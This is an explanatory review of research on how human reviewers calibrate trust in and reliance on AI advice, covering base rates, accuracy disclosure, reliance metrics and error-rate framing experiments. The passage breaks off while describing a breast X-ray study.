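# How human reviewers calibrate trust in AI advice: base rates versus worked cases

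## The reviewer's decision, and two kinds of evidence about an AI

Many organisations now have an AI system produce a first answer and a person, the reviewer, decide whether to accept, change or reject it. A radiologist decides whether a lesion that an AI has marked on a knee scan is really there. A programmer merges AI-written code or sends it back. A paid rater judges whether a sentence from a chatbot's answer is true, and the developer uses thousands of such ratings to train or test the next model. Each reviewer judges one output at a time and brings to it some idea of how good the AI is. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments for decades on how people form that idea and whether it helps them judge a particular output.

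Having a person review an AI's advice is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches errors. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how this can fail when people rate AI answers. A rater who gets an assistant's verdict along with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, and then the rater adds nothing. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject an answer that was correct.

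### Trust and reliance

In this field, trust is the reviewer's belief or feeling that they can depend on the AI, and reliance is acting on the AI's output. Either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that a shortage of time can also lead reviewers to rely on advice they don't trust. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will accept.

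Over-reliance means accepting AI outputs that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting outputs that are right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-generated code containing a security hole, despite having the expertise to act differently. Older research on automation divides over-reliance into commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of that research, found both errors among novices and experts.

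Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Trust calibration is how closely a reviewer's trust in an AI matches its reliability. A reviewer can have well-calibrated trust without relying on the AI appropriately. For example, a reviewer who correctly believes that an AI is right 85% of the time may still accept every one of its mistakes.

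In most experiments, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. The first answer shows what the person would have done without the AI, so any change is probably the effect of the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs at once, is typical of current practice. Participants took a short quiz on the procedure, did three practice tasks in which they learned the correct answer after deciding, and then made 50 predictions with AI advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this answer-advice-answer plan. Four presented the question and the advice together, including some that used both plans.

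### Numbers and cases

Reviewers can be prepared with error statistics or worked cases. Error statistics summarise how often, and in which direction, an AI errs. The simplest is a stated accuracy, a single figure that the reviewer hears before starting. A worked case is one example shown to the reviewer in full, with the AI's output and the correct answer.

In principle, a reviewer can use an error statistic to decide how much weight a piece of advice deserves. People who lack one seem to improvise. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for "data-generating process") reports an experiment in which people received a verdict from an algorithm of unknown reliability. It concludes that people may use a rule that favours their first view and depends on how confident they were and whether the advice agreed with them, rather than treating the advice as a signal of known strength. A reliability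 figure would supply the missing quantity, but people might still misuse it.

A worked case could teach a reviewer what the AI's mistakes look like, but how much there is to learn depends on the kind of mistake. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no recognisable pattern, from systematic ones. If every error is random, no number of examples will help, and the best policy is to always follow whichever is right more often, the AI or the person. But if an AI regularly misreads scans that contain metal implants, a few examples might be enough for a radiologist to spot the next such error.

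However, worked cases are a poor guide to how often an AI fails. Ten failures on a training page look the same whether the AI fails once in ten outputs or once in ten thousand. To estimate the rate, a reviewer would need to see a representative sample of cases, including successes, and count the failures.

The two kinds of preparation may also draw on the two kinds of thinking that psychological theories distinguish, intuitive and deliberative. Intuitive judgement is fast and takes little effort, as when a reviewer rejects an output because it resembles a failure they have seen. Deliberative judgement is slow and takes effort and working memory, as when a reviewer uses a table to work out what share of an AI's warnings are false.

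### One thousand outputs

Suppose a team produces 1,000 pieces of code and 50 of them (5%) are flawed. That 5% is the base rate, which is how often something happens in a whole class of cases, before anyone looks at a particular case. An AI checker reads all 1,000 pieces and flags 90% of the flawed ones and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones.

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
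| Flawed | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The checker correctly flags 45 flawed pieces and correctly passes 855 sound ones, so it is right about 900 of 1,000 pieces, or 90%. But 95 of its 140 flags are wrong, which gives it a false discovery rate (the share of positive calls that are wrong) of 68%. Its false omission rate (the share of negative calls that are wrong) is 5/860, or 0.6%.

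A reviewer who hears "90% accurate" may assume that each flag is 90% likely to be right, but the true figure is 32%. The mistake, which is common, is to give the base rate too little weight. Before the check, the odds that a piece is flawed are 1 to 19. A flag is nine times as likely on a flawed piece as on a sound one (90% against 10%). That is strong evidence, but because flaws are rare, it raises the odds only to 9 to 19, or 9 chances in 28.

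Accuracy alone doesn't show any of this. A checker that passed everything would be 95% accurate on the same code and would catch no flaws. The two rates also vary between workplaces because they depend on how much of the code is flawed. If 30% of the code were flawed, the same checker would still be 90% accurate, but its false discovery rate would fall to 21% and its false omission rate would rise to 4.5%. So a reviewer needs rates for the mix of cases they actually see.

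A reviewer who has the right rates can expect to overturn about two flags in three, and knows to spend little time on passes unless a missed flaw would do great harm. Error statistics can therefore help the reviewer decide which outputs to accept, but they describe only groups of outputs. The table doesn't show which of the 140 flags are the 45 real flaws and which are the 95 false alarms, so the reviewer has to examine the code to tell them apart.

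### The limit of an average

A single accuracy figure gives the reviewer even less to go on. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time, a reviewer working alone is right 70% of the time, and the reviewer has no idea which of the AI's outputs are wrong. If the reviewer accepts every output, 85% of the final answers are right. That falls to about 83% (0.85 × 85% + 0.15 × 70%) if the reviewer tries to be more careful by matching acceptance to reliability, accepting 85% of the outputs and answering the other 15% alone. Those 15% are a random sample, so the AI would have been right on 85% of them.

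The general rule is short. Let p be the AI's overall accuracy, s the share of outputs that the reviewer sets aside, a the AI's accuracy on that share, and h the reviewer's own accuracy on it. The outputs that the reviewer keeps contribute p − sa correct answers and the reviewer contributes sh, so

final accuracy = p + s(h − a).

The reviewer improves on the AI only if h is greater than a, meaning that they do better than the AI on the outputs they set aside. A reviewer who is weaker overall can still do this if they set aside outputs on which the AI does badly.

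Schoeffer and colleagues prove a version of this for yes-or-no questions, where overriding the AI means giving the opposite answer. Guessing lowers accuracy more in this case. For example, overriding a random 15% of an 85%-accurate AI's answers gives 74.5%. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a reviewer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones can never expect to beat the AI, however many outputs they accept. They also show that the number of outputs accepted does little by itself to determine the final score. If an AI is right on seven questions out of ten and the reviewer accepts exactly seven answers, the score may be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, depending on which seven. Choosing the seven at random gives 58% on average.

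Results from a study of fact-checking at Google DeepMind are very close to the invented numbers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot. The AI was right on 87.7%, individual raters on 75.1%, and a majority vote among the raters on 80.6%. The AI also gave each of its judgments a confidence score, which is its estimate of the chance that the judgment was right. On the 280 sentences with the lowest scores, the AI was right on only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the people. Using human answers for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

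The formula accounts for the gain of 1.6 points, which is about 15% of the sentences times a difference of 10.8 points. If the researchers had handed over 280 sentences at random, the total would have fallen to roughly 86.7%. However, the raters did not have to recognise the AI's weak spots themselves, because a rule based on the confidence score picked the sentences. The improvement was also small, even with good selection, because the AI was already right on most of the material.

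Any experiment on preparing reviewers therefore has to test both whether the information changes how much people rely on the AI and whether it changes which outputs they accept. Information that changes only how much they rely on the AI can stop their accuracy from falling below the AI's own, which helps where people reject too many outputs, but it cannot raise their accuracy above the AI's.

### Measuring how much and which

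Some common measures cover only half of that question, because they don't depend on whether the AI was right. The agreement fraction is how often the final answer matches the AI's. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to adopt the advice. The equivalent for numerical estimates is "weight of advice", which is how far people move towards the AI's figure.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of how well people judge when to rely on AI advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person switches to the right answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep their answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. A person who always follows the advice scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR. Someone who switches at random, however often, gets scores that add up to about 100%. A sum well above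 100% indicates that the person can tell good advice from bad.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. Without the highlights, RAIR was 30% and RSR 72%, meaning that participants switched 30% of the time when the AI was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. This looks like a general reluctance to switch, though Schemmer and colleagues read the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With the highlights, the scores were 39% and 69%, so people were modestly better at choosing which advice to take. The rise in RAIR was only just significant, and final accuracy, 54% in one group and 56% in the other, did not differ reliably.

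Two more recent experiments show how easily a change in how often people follow AI advice can be mistaken for better judgement. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), wrong advice misled participants who had used AI before 32% of the time, and those who had not 40% of the time. Most of this difference is because experienced users followed the AI less overall. They also switched less often when the AI was right and they were wrong (47% against 51%).

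*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports, by contrast, that adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations increased acceptance of right and wrong advice by statistically indistinguishable amounts, and people corrected about the same share of wrong advice with explanations (38%) as without them (40%). When an AI is right more often than not, accepting more of its advice, both right and wrong, raises the appropriate reliance score.

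*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) splits reviewers' lost performance into two parts. It counts reliance only where the person and the AI disagree, and compares participants with an ideal reviewer who always makes the best possible choice between the two answers. The framework then restricts the ideal reviewer to following the AI at the same rate as the participants. The resulting drop in the ideal reviewer's score is the loss from relying too much or too little. The remaining gap between the restricted score and the participants' actual score is the loss from accepting the wrong outputs.

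When they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law-school admission questions, nearly all the loss was of the second kind. Participants had relied on the AI somewhat too much, as the original researchers suspected, but relying on it the right amount would have gained them very little. The ideal reviewer is a demanding standard because the main calculation effectively lets that reviewer choose with hindsight, but a coarser estimate led to the same conclusions.

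A second reanalysis, of an earlier hotel-review experiment, suggests that showing reviewers an AI's average accuracy may affect which outputs they accept, as well as how many. Guo and colleagues found that people who saw the accuracy figure lost less from accepting the wrong outputs than people who saw highlighted words. However, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal reviewer gained almost nothing over always following it, so the experiment is a poor test of how well people choose which outputs to accept.

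### Objections to the measures

Researchers disagree about how to count cases where the reviewer and the AI agree from the start. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measure reliance using only the AI's advice and the final answer. By that measure, a person who starts with the same wrong answer as the AI and keeps it has over-relied, even though the advice didn't change their answer. RAIR and RSR exclude such cases.

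*Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, includes cases where the AI agreed with the person's first answer. When that answer was right, it counts reliance as appropriate only if the person became more confident. Across six studies with more than 300 medical professionals reading scans, heart traces and endoscopy videos, it put appropriate reliance at 28%. The remaining 72% is not a measure of how often clinicians relied badly on the AI, because it includes cases where they were right, the AI agreed, and their confidence didn't rise. The AI contradicted their first opinion in only 27% of cases. The results for those cases are easier to interpret. Clinicians kept their own answer 72% of the time, and under-reliance was more common than over-reliance.

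Schoeffer and colleagues criticize the answer-advice-answer plan because many real reviewers see the AI's output before forming their own answer, and because people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. The plan could therefore exaggerate under-reliance.

The choice of test cases also matters. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate but picked the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. This is a sensible way to study which advice people accept, because it produces plenty of errors to measure, but it provides little evidence of how much they would rely on the same AI in ordinary use. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies recruited novices, who may have lacked the knowledge to catch an error.

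All these measures also assume that a reviewer either accepts or rejects an output. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object that clinicians often accept only part of a recommendation, and that a wrong AI diagnosis may still prompt a doctor to order a useful test. Ibrahim and colleagues find the assumption even weaker for chatbots, because their answers can be partly right and their influence builds up over many turns. For chatbots, they suggest measuring how much the final text differs from the user's own draft, whether people check sources, and whether they achieve their goals.

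## Told an accuracy figure, then shown the results

The number reviewers are most likely to get is a model's stated accuracy, usually the share of answers it got right on held-out data, which its developers kept out of training. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three large experiments on how people use this figure and whether it still matters after they have seen the model perform. The AI was an ordinary machine-learning classifier, and the reviewers were members of the public on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

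### Predicting second dates

Each participant made forty predictions about real speed dates. For each one, they read a profile of one dater, which included details such as age and field of study, how much the dater valued qualities such as sincerity and fun, and how the dater had rated their date. The participant predicted whether the dater wanted to see the date again, saw the model's yes-or-no prediction, and could then change their own prediction.

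In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, Yin and colleagues randomly varied what the instructions said about the model. Some participants read nothing about its accuracy. Others read that it had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of speed daters, and the figure appeared again beside every prediction. After twenty predictions, a feedback screen showed participants their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. They then made twenty more predictions. Everyone saw the same dates and the same model predictions, so differences between the groups came from the stated figure.

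Yin and colleagues used the agreement and switch fractions to measure how often people followed the model. At the end, they also asked participants to rate from one to ten how much they had trusted it in each half. In the first half, before the feedback screen, the stated accuracy affected all three measures. It accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switching (an eta squared of 0.061), 4.9% of the variation in self-reported trust and 3.6% of the variation in agreement.

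These effects are modest. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), who later ran a related experiment, summarise them in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*. People who saw no accuracy figure ended up agreeing with the model about 75% of the time, compared with about 80% for people who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate.

People told that the model was 60% or 70% accurate behaved much like people given no figure, and only those told 90% or 95% followed it more often. Some participants earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer, but this made no detectable difference to how often they followed the model.

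### After the feedback screen

Once people had seen the model score 80%, the stated figure mattered much less. Its share of the variation fell from 6.1% to 1.4% for switching and from 4.9% to 0.8% for self-reported trust.

Switching went up in every group after people saw the results, even among those who had read that the model was 95% accurate and had just learned that it was right only 80% of the time. If people had adjusted the stated figure towards what they had seen, trust would have risen among those who had read 60% and fallen among those who had read 95%. The gap narrowed because people with low figures, or none, increased their switching more.

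An exploratory analysis by Yin and colleagues suggests that people were comparing the model with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model in the first half, so the feedback screen showed nearly everyone that the model was better at the task than they were.

The other two experiments varied how well the model did. In one, 757 people read a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, and the model then got either 55% or 100% of the first twenty predictions right. After a perfect score, people who had read 90% still switched more than people who had read 60%. After a score of 55%, the difference disappeared. In the other experiment, 1,042 new participants read either 50% or 90%, and the stated figure still mattered after a score of 55%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the wider gap between the two figures. The score people saw also changed how often they followed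 the model, whichever figure they had read.

A good statistician would do some of this too. A model that is 90% accurate gets 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is only weak evidence against the stated figure. The same model would get 11 or fewer right about six times in 100,000. A reviewer who sees a score that low should conclude that the figure does not hold for these cases, perhaps because they differ from the test data. But Yin and colleagues warn that people may give up on an accurate model because its first few results are poor.

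Participants saw the model's results only as a second number. They were told how many of its predictions were wrong but not which ones, so they couldn't learn what its mistakes looked like. The experiments show that an accuracy figure changes how much people rely on a model, but the agreement and switch fractions don't measure whether the figure helps them choose which outputs to accept.

### A figure with an explanation

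Gaole He and colleagues wondered whether people under-use accurate systems because they don't understand what a percentage means. They had 281 people approve or reject ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. Some participants saw only the advice. Some also read that the system was 75% accurate. The rest read the figure with an analogy saying the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine, or French trains at running on time.

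Neither the figure nor the analogies changed how often people agreed with the system, switched to its answer, took its right advice (RAIR) or resisted its wrong advice (RSR). Final accuracy was 54% with the advice alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with an analogy. The drop with analogies was statistically significant, but it was less than one loan in ten. Its cause is unclear, since reliance did not measurably change. He and colleagues suspect that the analogies made people more aware that the system could fail.

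It is also uncertain how much the analogies helped people understand the figure. Overall, people who read one did not report understanding the system better than other participants did. Those who knew the subject of their analogy well reported better understanding than those who didn't, but He and colleagues did not test whether they actually understood it better. In a follow-up, 248 people worked with all three analogies in turn. They were far more familiar with weather forecasts than with French trains, but they relied on the system to the same extent with both analogies.

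Even a reviewer who understands "75% accurate" can't act on it without knowing how accurate they would be alone. In a pilot, 20 people judged the loans without advice and got 43% right. The system was right on seven of the ten loans in the main experiment, so a participant who accepted all its advice would have scored 70%, well above the average in any group. He and colleagues think people overestimated their own skill. That fits the speed-dating results, where people followed the model more after seeing their own score next to the model's.

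To do better than 70%, participants had to spot the system's three wrong outputs, and on average they showed no ability to do this. They made about 4.8 mistakes each, and roughly half of these came from agreeing with the system when it was wrong. They must therefore have agreed with about 80% of the three wrong outputs, compared with about 65% of the right ones. The difficulty of the loans probably explains much of this. If people's first answers are wrong more often than right, as they were in the pilot, those answers will match the system's errors more often than its correct outputs.

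A stated accuracy could not have fixed this, however well someone explained it, because it doesn't say which loans deserve a second look.

### What people assume without a figure

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Yin and colleagues found no increase in reliance at stated accuracies of 60% or 70%, and He and colleagues tested only 75%. Perhaps a stated figure changes behaviour only when it differs from what people would otherwise have assumed.

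An experiment with a language model supports this idea. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave 545 people transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed who was genuine in five transcripts, then saw guesses from a system built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and could change their answers to match. The researchers picked the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. They told about half the participants its score.

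| AI's accuracy | Switched, score hidden | Switched, score disclosed | Change in accuracy, score hidden | Change in accuracy, score disclosed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

(The switching rates are shares of all transcripts, and the last two columns compare final answers with first guesses.)

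People who did not know the AI's score switched about equally often whether it was right once or three times out of five. When Bhattacharya and colleagues asked these participants how many of its guesses were right, they said about three out of five on average, regardless of the actual number. Telling people the score reduced switching for the two AIs that did worse than people expected, and made no reliable difference for the one that met expectations. If people assume similar accuracy in other systems, that would also explain why figures of 60% to 75% had so little effect on speed-dating and loan decisions.

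The evidence that disclosure made people more accurate is weaker. With the 20% AI, people who did not know the score lost five points by switching, while people who knew it lost nothing. But both groups finished at almost the same level, 26% and 25%, because those who knew the score had made worse initial guesses. With the 60% AI, people finished at 46% to 48%, although they could have reached 60% by accepting every guess. Even those who knew the AI's exact accuracy on the outputs in front of them, which real reviewers never know, missed most of the possible gain.

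More detailed statistics may not be enough either. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 participants judged whether people in photographs were over or under 21, stating a probability before and after each piece of advice from a machine-learning aid. About half of them learned the aid's overall accuracy and how often it gave each verdict for people over and under 21. With or without these statistics, participants changed their estimates most when the aid contradicted a confident view, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a confident view.

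Someone who applied the error rates correctly would change their estimate most when they were unsure. For example, if an AI is right 80% of the time whether the true answer is yes or no, its "yes" should raise a 50% belief to 80%, but a 5% belief only to 17%. The people who had the statistics did not follow this pattern.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison of stated and observed accuracy with a modern chatbot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) note that no study of persuasion by language models had systematically varied either kind of accuracy. Their experiments vary observed accuracy.

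### When the stated figure is false

In his blog post *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (2025), Jason Collins objects to researchers giving participants a false accuracy figure and then describing their reliance on the AI as a bias. His example is a 47-person experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020).

The participants predicted whether students would pass a course, with advice from a simple statistical model. They read that the model was 85% accurate, then did fifteen practice cases that the researchers had chosen to match that figure. The model was right 70.8% of the time on the full data that the practice cases came from, and 66.5% of the time on separate test data. For the main task, the researchers also reversed eight of its correct predictions, so only 58.3% of the advice that participants saw was right. The researchers interpreted agreement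 with this advice as a sign of anchoring bias, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point.

Collins replies that the participants had good reason to trust the model, because the researchers had given them an accuracy figure and their own practice had confirmed it. A sensible person would start the main task strongly believing that the advice was usually right and would need a good deal of contrary evidence to abandon that belief. He compares this to one of his children telling him that a coin is normal and then flipping two heads, which would barely change his belief that the coin is fair.

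Rastogi and colleagues defend the false figure as realistic, since a model may do worse on new data than on the data its developers used. That is a good reason to study the situation, but it doesn't mean the participants reasoned badly. Someone who weighed the available evidence perfectly could also have over-relied on the AI. The experiment therefore can't show how prone people are to anchoring on AI advice, or how much they would over-rely on a system whose accuracy they knew.

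Comparisons within the experiment survive the criticism. Everyone read the same false figure, so it can't explain why people rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had ten seconds to decide and 67% of the time when they had twenty-five. (That result has other weaknesses. The sample was small, and the effect was only just statistically significant.)

In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues tried several ways of allotting time. From their charts, Collins finds that whenever people followed less of the wrong advice, they also followed less of the right advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The different time allotments affected how much people relied on the AI, but there was little sign that people got better at choosing when to rely on it.

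The objection is also weak against Yin and colleagues. They built four models that actually scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 held-out speed daters, and all four made the same predictions for the forty dates in the experiment. The 95% figure still overstated the model's accuracy on those forty dates. But Yin and colleagues base their conclusions on differences between groups, and they don't call anyone's reliance a bias. Researchers can also avoid the problem. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants read that an AI was 85% accurate, which was true of both the full set of images and the ones they saw.

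Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, raises a related worry that applies to honest studies too. Many people on sites like Mechanical Turk take part in one experiment after another, and they may often learn afterwards that the researchers misled them. If they have come to doubt instructions, they will give even a true accuracy figure less weight than a radiologist would give one from her own hospital. The small effects in the speed-dating experiments could then understate the effect of a trusted figure at work. Collins has no data on this and leaves the question open.

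## "80% correct" or "20% wrong": wording the same error rate

A developer can describe the same AI as 80% correct or 20% wrong. This choice of wording, which psychologists call framing, can change people's judgments even when the facts are identical. In a 1988 experiment by Levin and colleagues, people rated a medical treatment as more effective when they read that it had a 50% success rate than when they read that it had a 50% failure rate. If reviewers react to AI in the same way, quoting the error rate would be a very easy way to reduce over-reliance.

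Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this idea in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, and then tested a general warning with no figure.

### A colour test with a built-in flaw

Participants imagined they were clinicians looking for an invented disease in tissue samples. Each sample was a picture of dark and light cells, with between 20% and 80% of them dark. About half the participants had to call a sample positive if most of its cells were dark, and the rest had to do so if most were light. Everyone practised first and had to classify at least five of six samples correctly before going on.

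In the first phase, participants classified 60 samples, each shown under a label with a simulated AI's verdict. In Experiment 1, the AI was wrong about all ten samples that had 40% dark cells and right about the other fifty. This made it 83% accurate, which Vicente and Matute rounded to 80% in the instructions. None of those ten appeared among the first ten samples, so that participants wouldn't start with a bad impression of the AI.

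The researchers then announced that the AI was off, and participants classified 25 more samples alone. Five of these had the mix of cells that the AI had always got wrong. Vicente and Matute wanted to know whether people would keep making the AI's mistake without it.

Experiments 2 and 3 followed the same plan but moved the flaw to samples with 60% dark cells. The table gives the share of errors that people made on the type of sample the AI misjudged.

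| Experiment | What participants read | People | First phase (60 samples) | Second phase (25 samples, no AI) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
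| 3 | General warning, no AI in either phase | 78 | 4% | 6% |

(The figures for Experiment 2 are averages over two versions of the task, one in which the AI missed the disease and one in which it gave false alarms.)

### The two wordings compared

In Experiment 1, university students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong accepted the fewest wrong labels, and those who read no figure accepted the most. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error protects people better than stressing accuracy.

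The data don't establish that the two wordings had different effects. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups never differed significantly from each other, and in the second half of the AI phase the p-value for that comparison was .997. The conclusion that the wordings differed rests on comparisons with the group that had no figure. In that half, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group with no figure, while the "80% correct" group did not. But a significant result and a non-significant one can be close together, as they are here. Vicente and Matute applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Without it, the "80% correct" group would also have differed significantly from the group with no figure (p of about .015), and the two wordings still would not have differed significantly from each other (p of about .42).

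The experiment was also too small to rule out an effect of wording. A rough 95% interval for the difference in the AI phase, calculated from the averages and standard deviations, runs from 5 points in favour of "80% correct" to 19 points in favour of "20% wrong". The standard deviations are large for averages this low, which suggests that most people accepted few or none of the wrong labels and a minority accepted most of them. Four more people from that minority in one group would be enough to produce the whole difference between the groups.

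At the end, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. People who had read no figure said 22% on average, the closest to the true rate, yet they had accepted the most wrong labels. The "20% wrong" group said 27% and the "80% correct" group said 35%. The 35% is odd, and some people in that group may have entered the AI's success rate by mistake, since the group's answers were much more spread out.

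### A warning without a number

In Experiment 2, all participants read that recommendations from AI diagnostic systems can help reduce human error. Half also read that such systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and make mistakes. This warning cut acceptance of wrong labels from about 30% to 17%. The comparison group read only the endorsement, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a warning to an endorsement, which may be larger than the effect of a warning alone.

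Vicente and Matute also suspected that people would be quicker to accept a false alarm than a missed disease, because a miss seems more dangerous. There was some sign of this in Experiment 1, but no reliable difference in either of the later experiments.

Experiment 3 repeated the comparison and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. While the AI was on, the warning that it could fail made almost no difference. Unwarned participants got 35% of the critical samples wrong and warned participants 32%, which was still eight times the 4% error rate of people working alone.

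The AI helped on one type of sample, those with 40% dark cells, where its advice was correct. People working alone got 13% of these wrong, compared with 3% to 5% for people with the AI. But people still made more mistakes overall with the AI. The average error rates for all 60 samples add up to about 3.8 mistakes per person with the AI and a warning, 3.9 with the AI and no warning, and 1.9 with no AI.

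It is unclear why the warning worked in Experiment 2 but not in Experiment 3. Both recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers, and used the same message. Experiment 3 added a notice saying whether the AI was on or off, which seems unlikely to matter much. Perhaps the warning has a small effect that, by chance, looked larger in Experiment 2 and didn't show up in Experiment 3.

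### Errors that outlast the AI

The second phase measures the mistakes people make after the AI is turned off, which ordinary reliance scores leave out. A person who gets a sample wrong in this phase has no label to defer to, so they must have picked up the mistake while working with the AI, perhaps by treating its labels as examples of how to classify a borderline sample.

Unwarned participants clearly did pick it up, getting 24% of the critical samples wrong in the second phase of Experiment 3, against 6% for people who had never seen the AI's labels. Vicente et al. (2025) found the same carry-over among 86 medical students on a similar task, so it isn't limited to people with no interest in medicine.

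The evidence that a warning prevents carry-over is mixed. The strongest evidence is from Experiment 2, where warned participants made about half as many errors as unwarned ones, and the benefit did not appear to shrink once the AI was off. In Experiment 1, the groups did not differ reliably in the second phase. In Experiment 3, Vicente and Matute argue that the warning worked because warned participants, at 15%, did not differ significantly from people who had never had the AI. This inference has the same weakness as the similar one in Experiment 1. Warned and unwarned participants did not differ significantly either, and without the correction for multiple comparisons, the warned group would have done significantly worse than the group with no AI (p of about .04).

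The second phase also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In Experiment 3, people who had worked with the AI tended to classify these in the direction of its error more often than people who hadn't. Neither the accuracy figures in Experiment 1 nor the warning in Experiment 2 had a detectable effect on this tendency.

### Other tests of the wording

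In *The effect of message framing and timing on the acceptance of artificial intelligence's suggestion*, Kim and Song (2020) compared the same three conditions: a 20% error rate, 80% accuracy, or no information. People accepted the AI's suggestion more, and found it more reasonable, when they read nothing about its performance. According to Vicente and Matute, neither this experiment nor Kim and Song's 2023 follow-up found a difference between the two wordings.

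These results agree with Experiment 1 better than Vicente and Matute's conclusion suggests. In both, people given a figure, however worded, tended to follow the AI less than people given none. One explanation is that any accuracy figure below 100% reminds people that the AI can fail. Another is that people had assumed the AI was more than 80% accurate.

In an older experiment, Lacson and colleagues (2005) had people look for a target letter among other letters with help from an automated aid, which they described as either 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Vicente and Matute report that the wording did influence how people used the aid, but they don't give the size or direction of the effect.

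The difference between the tasks might explain the conflicting results. People looking for a letter in a cluttered display can be unsure what they saw, which gives them more reason to rely on their impression of the aid. In the tissue task, most people could see the answer. Participants in Kim and Song's 2023 study chose items for surviving in a desert, and they may have had opinions but no way to check them. This is a guess, because nobody has varied both the wording and the difficulty of the task in one experiment. Chance is a simpler possible explanation, since the studies are so small.

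Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust in Human-Vehicle Collaboration*, also found that wording had no significant effect on trust or on how often people took the advice. In a simulator, 30 people used an automated car that advised them to brake or drive on at a foggy junction. Before each of 16 drives, they read about either the chance of success or the chance of failure, in words such as "relatively high" or "relatively low". The car's reliability did matter. People followed 100%, 76% and 52% of its suggestions when it was right 100%, 75% and 50% of the time, and they made the correct choice on 98% of drives. They could see whether a pedestrian was there, so they had little need for a description of the system.

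The wording of the advice itself may matter as little as the wording of its error rate. *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) reports that presenting an AI's recommendations in positive or negative terms did not significantly affect people's decisions.

### General caution or a better eye for errors

A warning could reduce over-reliance by making reviewers more sceptical of all AI output, or by helping them notice which outputs are wrong. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tried to separate these effects. They trained students to find cancers in breast X-rays on which a computer aid had sometimes drawn a red box. When an X-ray contained a cancer, the aid drew the box around it 60% of the time, drew it in the wrong place 20% of the time, and drew no box the other 20%.

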